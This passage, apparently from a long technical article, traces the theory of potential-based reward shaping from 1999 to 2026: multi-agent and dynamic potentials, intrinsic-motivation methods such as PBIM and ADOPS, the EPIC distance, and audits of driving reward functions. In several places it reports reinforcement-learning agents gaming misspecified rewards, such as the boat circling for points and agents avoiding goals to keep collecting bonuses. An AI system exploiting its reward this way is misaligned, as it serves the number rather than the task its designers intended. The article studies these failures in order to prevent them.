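DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. But according to OpenAI, nobody at the company added the points to help the agent learn, and there was no separate reward for finishing. OpenAI described the reward function as misspecified. If finishing the race had been the task reward and the points an addition to it, a designer could have corrected the points with the 1999 formula. Because the points were the whole reward, potential-based shaping would have preserved the circling.

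Clark and Amodei suggested that an agent could instead learn from human demonstrations or from people's ratings of its behaviour, or infer players' usual goals from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat going in circles.

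## 2011 to 2026: extensions of the guarantee

The 1999 theorem covers a single agent with a potential function that never changes. It would not have covered OpenAI Five even if every added reward had been potential-based, because several heroes were learning at once. It also does not cover many other systems, because their potentials come from estimates that improve during training, their episodes stop at a time limit, or their added reward is a novelty bonus, which depends on everything the agent has seen so far.

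From 2011 on, researchers extended the theorem to these cases. The extensions mostly concern which policies stay optimal. As Bahrpeyma points out, theorists have done much less work on when shaping makes a task easier to learn.

### Several agents and several goals

When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. There may be no single best policy for shaping to preserve, so theorists ask whether it preserves the Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

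Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping keeps the equilibria of the original game. Lu and colleagues, whose paper was under review at the time, proved the same for general-sum stochastic games, which have many states and in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. They also proved that if the added rewards are not potential-based, there may be transitions and task rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

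Each player $i$ can have its own potential $\Phi_i$, as long as it is zero in terminal states. The argument follows the 1999 proof. In an equilibrium, player $i$'s policy has an expected return at least as high as any alternative's, given the other players' policies. Shaping subtracts $\Phi_i(s)$ from both sides of this inequality, so it still holds.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent. A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one it finds, but some equilibria are much better than others. Suppose two robots each walk to room A or room B, where the episode ends. They get 10 each if they meet in A, 2 each if they meet in B and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting in B is an equilibrium, because a robot that goes to A alone gets nothing.

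Suppose each robot now has a potential of 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, it gains 1 on entering A and loses 1 when the episode ends, so meeting in A and meeting in B are both still equilibria. But a robot that receives an early reward in A will probably go there more often while it is learning, which makes the pair more likely to settle on the payoff of 10. A potential that favoured B could lead them to settle on 2. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) lists both faster learning and better final joint policies as possible benefits of shaping for several agents.

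A single agent can also have conflicting goals, such as speed and low fuel use, with a separate reward for each. The policies worth considering are those on the Pareto front, which no other policy improves on for one goal without doing worse on another. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves this front unchanged, for one agent or several.

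### Potentials that change during training

A designer rarely has a good potential before training starts. One remedy is to use the agent's own value estimates, so that the potential improves as the agent learns. The earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes. Devlin and Kudenko removed this assumption by attaching a time to each potential:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t'}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

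Here $t$ is the time at which the agent reached $s$, and $t'$ is the time at which it reaches $s'$.

The times matter because the sum telescopes only if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential added when it arrived. Suppose an agent goes from A to B to C, without discounting. A has a potential of 0, and B has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives. An update then raises B's potential to 5, and C has a potential of 6 when the agent gets there. The formula uses B's potential on arrival for both steps, so they earn 3 − 0 = 3 and 6 − 3 = 3. The total is 6, the potential of C minus that of A, as in the original telescoping sum. If the program looked up B's potential again after the update, the second step would earn only 6 − 5 = 1, and the total would drop to 4 because the agent was in B during the update.

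Bahrpeyma adds that the potentials must be available when the agent makes its decisions. They must also stay within fixed bounds if the task never ends, and if it does end, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over to changing potentials, because a designer can't fill the starting table with values that only become known halfway through training.

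Deep reinforcement learning systems often store past steps in a replay buffer and train on each of them many times, which can break the pairing. Suppose the buffer holds a step from a state with potential 2 to a state with potential 4, which earned a shaping reward of 2, and the potentials have since grown to 12 and 14. A program that recomputes only the arrival term would now credit the step with 14 − 2 = 12, while one that recomputes both terms would get 2 again. Bahrpeyma points out that recomputing both terms gives ordinary potential-based shaping for the current potential, but the shaped task then changes after every update. The theorem doesn't show how well a neural network learns under those changes.

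Bahrpeyma also warns against applying the result to potentials that depend on the learner, for example on its network weights or replay buffer. A guarantee can then hold for a larger process whose states include these parts of the learner, but this alone does not show that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original task.

### Episodes that end

According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), Eck and colleagues noticed in 2016 that potential-based shaping can fail when episodes end, and Grześ provided a fix in 2017. The failure comes from the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on the final state $s_N$, and the agent can often choose that state.

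Suppose an agent stands at a junction whose potential is 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The left exit gives a task reward of 1, the right exit gives 0.5, and either one ends the episode. The designer wrongly guesses that the right exit is better and gives it a potential of 1.

| Exit | Task reward | Total if the right exit has potential 1 | Total if both exits have potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
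| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 |

With the nonzero potential, the agent does best by taking the right-hand exit, which is the wrong one. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem. In a task that never ends, the agent would stay at that exit forever and receive 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 on every step. Discounted to the junction, those losses total −0.9, which cancels the gain from reaching the exit. If the episode ends there, the agent keeps the gain and avoids the losses.

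Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero at the last step, whichever state the agent is in. The designer can still use the guess about the right-hand side by giving a potential of 1 to a cell just before the exit. The agent then gains 0.9 on entering the cell and loses 1 on the next step. Discounted back to the junction, that loss is also worth 0.9, so it cancels the gain.

The rule also applies to episodes that stop at a time limit. A state can then have a potential of 5 in the middle of an episode and 0 if time runs out there. An agent that can't see the clock can't tell from the state when the resulting loss will occur.

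### Turning any advice into a potential

Advice about actions can be hard to express as a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, a step from one to the other earns an added reward of 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice has no effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let the expert write the added reward directly, as any function $R^\dagger$, and have the program find a suitable potential. In their 20-by-20 grid, $R^\dagger$ was a bonus of 1 for each move right or down.

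Their method trains a second value function, $\Phi(s,a)$, alongside the agent's own. It learns from the same steps, but its reward is $-R^\dagger$. Once it has converged, it satisfies the Bellman equation for the agent's policy, which for a single predictable step is

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$$

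The left-hand side has the form of look-ahead advice, so the expert's reward appears to have become potential-based. When steps are random, the equality holds on average.

With look-ahead advice, an agent has to add the potential back to its Q-values before choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that if the potential changes over time, the agent needs to add back only the initial potential, $\Phi_0$, and nothing if $\Phi_0$ is zero. In their grid experiment, an agent trained this way learned much faster than one without advice.

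In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Anna Harutyunyan, the first author of the 2015 paper, found a mistake in the calculation. Adding back $\Phi_0$ is correct only for the first action of a run. At every later step, the shaping has lowered each action's value by its current potential, $\Phi_t(s,a)$, which is no longer zero.

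The 2015 paper's algebra suggests the same problem. If the shaping reward comes to equal $R^\dagger$ on average, the agent learns from $R + R^\dagger$, the same sum from which an agent in the grid had learned to stay away from the goal. The earlier experiments didn't reveal this because they tested the new method only with helpful advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method with bad advice in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.3$. Their "expert" gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, entering the goal gives a return of 1, while stepping away and back forever collects the expert's reward on every other step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.09)$, or about 1.1. As one would expect, the agent never settled on the optimal policy, even when they made it explore more.

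They then corrected the method by adding back the current potential. The agent now found the optimal policy despite the bad advice, but good advice made it learn more slowly than no advice. To see why, suppose both tables start at zero, the second value function learns at a rate of 0.1, and the agent takes a recommended action that earns 1 from the expert. The potential of that action falls to −0.1. The shaping reward for the step uses the old potential of zero, so the Q-value doesn't change. The sum of the two is then −0.1 for the recommended action and 0 for the actions the agent hasn't tried.

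Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and keeps the advice in the separate table $\Phi$. It chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

$\Phi$ sums the negated advice, so subtracting it favours recommended actions. The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero. Like Skinner's trainer, PIES withdraws its help before training ends. In the small grid, the agent found the optimal policy even with bad advice. Good advice sped up learning in the small grid, the 20-by-20 grid and cart-pole.

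The result depends partly on $C$. In the small grid, the best setting removed bad advice after about five episodes and good advice after about fifty. The experimenters knew whether the advice was good, but a designer usually has to guess.

*MARS-RA* (2026), a paper on cooperating robots, repeats the original claim, citing the 2015 method as evidence that one can "safely embed arbitrary rewards" as changing potentials. It builds its own potentials from scores of how much each robot contributes, and these scores change during training. The potentials depend on state and time rather than on the action, so the mistake in the original claim doesn't affect them.

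### Bonuses for novelty

When the task reward is very rare, researchers often add a bonus for exploring, which is the most common kind of intrinsic motivation. One version, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to predict certain features of what the agent sees and rewards the agent where the predictions are poor, which tends to be in unfamiliar places. Such bonuses can distract an agent permanently. For example, an agent rewarded for surprise may stop in front of a television showing random images because it can never learn to predict them.

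The bonus for a state changes with every visit, so a fixed potential on states can't reproduce it. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues found a way to make nearly any such bonus safe, which they call potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). Let $F_t$ be the bonus at step $t$ and $U_t$ the discounted total of all bonuses from that step to the end of the episode. By definition,

$$F_t = U_t - \gamma\,U_{t+1}$$

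This already has the potential-based form, with $\Phi_t = -U_t$. The program doesn't need $U_t$ in advance, because it only has to give the bonus $F_t$ as usual.

The remaining problem is at the start of the episode. The bonuses add up to $U_0$, which depends on what the agent does, so the agent can still gain by chasing them. PBIM therefore takes everything back on the last step. In an episode of $N$ steps, numbered from 0, the agent receives its ordinary bonuses until the last step and then

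$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

The division makes up for discounting. In a three-step episode with $\gamma = 0.9$ and bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps, the agent loses 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.79, on the last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, this loss is 0.81 × 1.79 = 1.45, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses, 1 + 0.45.

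The same holds partway through. After the first step, the remaining shaping rewards have an expected discounted total of −1/0.9, or about −1.11. If the agent collects the bonus of 0.5 next, later shaping rewards offset it. The agent's choices can't change the total of −1.11, which depends only on the bonus it has already received, so the best policy is the same as without bonuses.

The proof applies only to bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions. RND meets this condition, unlike most versions of "empowerment", a reward for states where the agent has a lot of influence.

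Bonuses that always add up to zero can still help, because the agent learns about the early bonuses before it learns about the late deduction. Forbes and colleagues apply Laud and DeJong's idea of a reward horizon in reverse, deliberately lengthening the time the agent takes to learn that the bonuses cancel out. As a side effect, the agent may at first learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. A normalised version reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus on every step except the last, so that the final deduction is also about zero on average.

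Forbes and colleagues also proposed a wider family, generalized reward matching (GRM), which takes back each bonus after $D$ steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With $D = 0$, every bonus cancels at once. With $D = 1$, the ordinary steps earn $F_t - F_{t-1}/\gamma$, the formula for look-back advice with the bonus as the potential. With a long enough delay, the method is PBIM. The general version of GRM can also spread a deduction over several steps, and they proved that this version includes every form of potential-based shaping that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies.

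They tested these methods in DoorKey, an eight-by-eight grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Only reaching the goal gives a task reward. The bonus was a constant $\alpha$ divided by the number of visits to the current state in that episode. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, waiting one step reduces the discounted task reward by at most 0.005, while a second visit to the same state adds a bonus of 0.0125. The agent therefore gets a higher return by delaying.

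| Added reward | Training steps to converge | Moves per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 635 |
| Bonus alone | 6.07 million | 62 |
| PBIM, not normalised | did not converge | 635 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51 |
| GRM with $D = 10$, normalised | 1.19 million | 38 |
| GRM with $D = 1$, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

In a milder setting with $\gamma = 0.99$, where the bonus did less harm, the bonus took 1.46 million steps on its own and 1.67 million with normalised PBIM. Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel processes, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

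### When the deduction grows too large

PBIM fails in long episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent without exploration bonuses rarely scores. Agents with PBIM never scored a point. GRM worked best with a delay of one step but still did worse than RND alone. PIES did well at first, then declined as its bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

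ADOPS, an alternative to potential-based shaping, changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions are best. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 4 in task reward, and neither leads to later bonuses. With bonuses of 1 and 3, the totals are 11 and 7. The first action is still better, so ADOPS leaves both bonuses unchanged. Potential-based shaping would have to remove the difference between them. With bonuses of 1 and 8, the totals would be 11 and 12, so ADOPS cuts the second bonus to just under 7.

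The necessity half of the 1999 theorem doesn't rule this out, because ADOPS uses estimates of how much actions are worth in the specific task. But the proof of its guarantee assumes that these estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy when a small change to it would be clearly better. The estimates are poor early in training, when exploration matters most, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version, ADOPES, that phases the corrections in gradually.

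All versions of ADOPS ended with higher scores than the earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy, with 20 runs for each. ADOPES also beat RND alone ($p = 0.038$), but this is modest evidence because it comes from one game and is one of many comparisons.

### Potentials on what the agent has learned

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object that PBIM takes back the reward for exploring when an episode ends, although what the agent learned is still useful in the next one. They treat learning as a decision process, a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state consists of the agent's current state and its whole history of states, actions and rewards. A policy for this process is a learning algorithm, because it tells the agent what to do after any history.

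A potential $\phi(h)$ can depend on the history $h$ and so reward the agent for gaining information. Shaping with $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$ provably always preserves the best learning algorithm for a given range of tasks, and no other form does so in every case. This helps when one system trains another to learn. In one test, an agent had ten pulls to find out which of two levers paid out with probability 0.9 and which with probability 0.1. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever lever had paid out first. The trained agent stopped switching levers sooner and still reached the best strategy. When the same number was given as a plain bonus, the agent learned to stick with the first lever that paid out, even when it was the bad one.

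Most designers want a good final policy for a single task, and for that the theorem also requires the potential to be bounded and never to fall during training. For example, an agent might face 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential equal to the number of different levers it has tried. After it has tried 40 levers, a new one gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1 and a familiar one gives 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4, so shaping favours exploration. After it has tried all 100, every pull gives a shaping reward of −10, so shaping no longer favours any lever. In general, a bounded potential that never falls must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can hardly distort the agent's choices. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

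Lidayan and colleagues also tested the idea in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gather enough speed for the other. A plain bonus for distance from the lowest point led the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. An ordinary potential based on the same distance didn't cause this problem, but it didn't help either, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back down, which it has to do to gain speed. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, doesn't penalise rolling back, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner with it.

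### Comparing reward functions

The theorem also affects how researchers compare two reward functions. Differences between their numbers may mean little if one is just a shaped version of the other. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward function into a standard form:

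$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn from distributions that the user chooses. If $R$ is a potential-based shaping reward, all the potentials cancel and the result is zero. Adding such a reward therefore leaves the standard form unchanged.

An example world has two states, A and B, both equally likely in the random draws. The first reward function gives 1 for every step that ends in B. The second adds potential-based shaping to the first, with $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

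| Step | First reward | Second reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The two original columns have a correlation of only about 0.75, although both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. EPIC measures the correlation $\rho$ between the standard forms, which is 1 here, and converts it to the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for the two functions in the table and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every reward also leaves the distance unchanged.

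A developer can use EPIC to compare a learned reward with a known one without training an agent on either. However, EPIC's random draws can include steps that are impossible in the task, and a reward model may give those steps meaningless scores.

A nonzero distance also doesn't show that two reward functions have different optimal policies. In the earlier maze with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus for steps towards G with no penalty for steps back leaves the best policy unchanged, but EPIC would measure a distance between the rewards with and without it. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of harmless changes for a task with known transition probabilities. A new reward $R_2$ keeps the same optimal actions exactly when there is a function $\psi$ on states such that

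$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\bigr] \le \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were already optimal. Here $S'$ is the random next state, and $\psi$ turns out to be the optimal value function under $R_2$. A designer can lower the reward for a bad action as much as desired without violating this condition, which potential-based shaping could not do for one action alone.

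They also worked out how far different kinds of data can determine a reward function. If a demonstrator chooses actions with softmax probabilities based on the actions' optimal values, even unlimited demonstrations can't distinguish a reward from a potential-based reshaping of it. The demonstrations also can't reveal how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 1.

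The 1999 theorem implies that the ambiguity about potentials is harmless, but the ambiguity about outcomes can matter if the developer reuses the learned reward elsewhere. For example, if the first outcome becomes nine times as likely as the second, the action is worth 0.2 on average under one reward function and 1 under the other.

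## 2021 to 2023: audits of how reward functions are written

EPIC can measure how far a reward function is from a correct one, but for most practical tasks nobody has a correct one to compare with. A self-driving car has to make progress, avoid collisions, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable, and someone has to turn all of that into one number per step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, which first circulated in 2021, looked at how researchers had done it. They wrote eight "sanity checks" for a reward function:

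| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving as well as good outcomes, with no argument that this is harmless |
| 2. Preferences | People agree that one trip is better than another, and the reward function ranks them the other way round |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward function accepts risks that people would refuse |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
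| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer kept adjusting the reward until the agent learned well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode |

Failing any of the first five means that the reward function has a fault. The last three are only warnings.

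Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and added some from specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details. The number of papers behind each result therefore varies.

### Shaping without a guarantee

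Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 reward functions contained shaping. Another 2 arguably did, and the remaining 4 did not. Some of the 13 penalised a car for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel, and one rewarded it for overtaking. These rewards and penalties usually encourage good or efficient driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

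Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers chosen for closer study. None of these eight separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee, so eight of the ten failed the first check. Only two of the eight acknowledged using reward shaping. All eight appeared between 2017 and 2020, about twenty years after Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem.

One defence of these papers is that most of the eight compared their trained cars on measures other than the return. If those measures define success, the whole reward function is only a training aid, and a fault in it matters only if it makes the trained car worse. Knox and colleagues object that readers then can't tell whether the algorithm or the reward caused a trained car to crash.

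### When a crash beats staying parked

For the second check, they compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They assumed that any reasonable person would prefer the car to stay parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns (in the tenth, collisions were impossible), and in seven of those nine the estimated return was higher for the trip that ended in a crash.

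One of the seven reward functions comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 503 before the collision. The collision subtracts 2, the reward for two metres of progress, and nearly all of that is for leaving the lane. The total is about 501, while a parked car gets 0.

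One of the seven papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also summed rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would not fix the CARLA reward, because the collision penalty comes last and would shrink more than the rewards before it.

### How many crashes are acceptable?

The two remaining papers passed the second check, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk their reward functions would accept. They looked for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

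$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

In one of the two, Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections. Its reward was −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds.

| Trip | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still until the 20-second limit | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
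| Gets across | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

Solving for $p$ gives 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Including the half-crossing that ends in the crash, the car covers about 5.6 crossings, or 0.11 km, per collision. If it travels any farther than that per collision, driving scores higher than staying still under the reward function.

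The other paper's reward function broke even at about 1 km per collision. (The appendix gives the wrong return for its crash, but recalculating it from the reward formula gives the same break-even point.) For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still break even, so all nine failed the third check.

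These break-even points depend on details that have little to do with safety. In scenes where something blocks the car's view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. If nothing else changed, the total penalty for staying still would be 3 instead of 1, and the car would break even at only about 50 metres per collision. Such changes don't alter the conclusion because the gap is so large. For the break-even point to reach 2,000 km per collision, roughly the drunk teenagers' record, the collision penalty in the 20-second version would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

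A penalty that large could teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the definition of the task should not depend on how well the agent currently drives, even though the right penalty for training it does. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or explicitly treating a lower penalty as shaping and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

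### Loopholes, omissions and tinkering

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes like the bicycle's circles. They suspect that designers had noticed any such behaviour during training and adjusted the reward to stop it. But they judged that all ten reward functions left out something important, such as passenger comfort or fuel. This judgment is subjective because it depends on their own list of what matters in driving.

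For eight of the 19 papers in the review, the researchers described how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had written down a weighted sum and then changed the weights or the terms until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Booth and colleagues later wrote that all the surveyed publications had reported trial and error, but the review had this information for only those eight.

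Knox and colleagues object to trial and error when it changes the definition of the task to suit the program that is supposed to solve it. They consider it appropriate for a separate shaping reward, or when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task should be.

Only 1 of the 10 papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and ending conditions. The researchers had clearly worked on their rewards rather than taking them as given, but most did not describe that work well enough for anyone to check it.

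Knox and colleagues also tried to write part of a driving reward themselves, and found it difficult. An obvious measure of progress, the share of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least put comfort, delay and injury in the same unit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

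The review covers one application, and the papers describe research prototypes, not cars on the road. Knox and colleagues suspect the same faults are common elsewhere, but their only evidence is informal conversations.

### A survey of 24 practitioners

Booth and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the driving review, surveyed practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. Of the 24 who completed the survey, 22 (92%) had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function, and 15 said they had shaped it.

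Respondents could choose several answers. Fifteen had started from a reward function someone else had written. To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a measure of performance. Only 2 scored example trajectories, a kind of test that would show whether a reward function scores crashing higher than parking.

When an agent stopped improving too early, 13 survey respondents had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. This is some evidence against the idea that practitioners leave the reward alone. However, the survey admitted only people who had designed a reward function in the past year, so it can't show how common it is to simply use a benchmark's reward.

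### Overfitting a reward function

The survey doesn't show whether trial and error does harm. Booth and colleagues suspected that this method produces rewards that work only with the algorithm the designer tested them on. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data well but new data badly.

Let $M(r, D)$ be the average performance on the true task of agents trained with reward $r$ in the learning contexts $D$. A learning context is a combination of algorithm, settings and environment. A reward $r_1$ is overfitted to a few contexts $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ with

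$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \qquad\text{but}\qquad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

where $D$ is the full range of contexts.

Suppose a team develops algorithm A and adjusts the reward until A scores 90, then runs algorithm B with the same reward and B scores 60. If the team had adjusted the reward for B instead, B might have scored 92 and A 65. The published comparison would favour A only because the team had fitted the reward to A. The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may fall without it even if the component is useless. Comparisons are even less reliable when the tuned reward is also the measure of success, as in the locomotion benchmark by Duan and colleagues.

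Booth and colleagues tested how much the learning context matters using a version of Hungry Thirsty, the grid task in which a reward function is four numbers. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and performance was the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. They tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, training ten agents on each for 2,000 episodes, and varied the discount factor $\gamma$ and the learning rate $\alpha$. They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Because neural networks take longer to train, this comparison used only 107 reward functions, all written by people in their later study.

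They ranked the reward functions in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
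| $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A tau of 0.07 means that two rankings order about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs the same way, compared with 50 expected by chance.

In one extreme case, the reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it were fed for an average of about 47 steps per episode with $\gamma = 0.8$ and about 6 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

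Some of this disagreement is expected, because the discount factor helps determine which policy is best, as it did with the one-sided bonus in the maze. A reward function can therefore describe a different task when $\gamma$ changes. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so the low correlation across learning rates is better evidence of overfitting. Chance also lowers all these correlations, because each ranking is based on ten runs per function. Booth and colleagues don't report how well two repeats of the same context agree, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

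Their follow-up tests give more reason to think that one reward function can work well across settings. The best function at $\gamma = 0.99$ gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it wasn't, and ignored thirst. Over 1,000 runs, it did at least as well at $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ as the functions that had originally ranked first at those values. This function is the task reward rescaled, with a small penalty on every step, and the two are equivalent because episodes have a fixed length. For both PPO and A2C, the task reward itself was the best of the 107 functions. The rescaled version's performance depended on the learning rate, however, and at $\alpha = 0.25$ it earned about 30% less than the best function for that setting.

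### Thirty people design a reward

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions. They call the participants experts, but a thorough course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. The group included one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 undergraduates, from four American universities.

Each participant had an hour to choose the four rewards, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid but struggled, so the other 18 used a four-by-four grid. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 97% shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

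Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by calculating its optimal policy and checking whether that policy kept the agent as well fed as the optimal policy for the task reward did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants were supposed to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were, so the other 16 (53%) had failed to encode the task.

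One participant's reward shows how this happens:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat, although the order of the four states looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water collects about 0.5 per step. In the four-by-four grid, the food can be nine moves away, and the agent has less than a 40% chance of reaching it without becoming thirsty. Eating would raise its reward by 0.5 per step, while becoming thirsty on the way would lower it by 0.55. In the best reward that Singh and colleagues had found, avoiding thirst was worth far less than eating.

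Most participants (83%) ranked the states from best to worst and gave them numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this way of reasoning the main cause of the invalid rewards, and it is also why the bicycle rode in circles.

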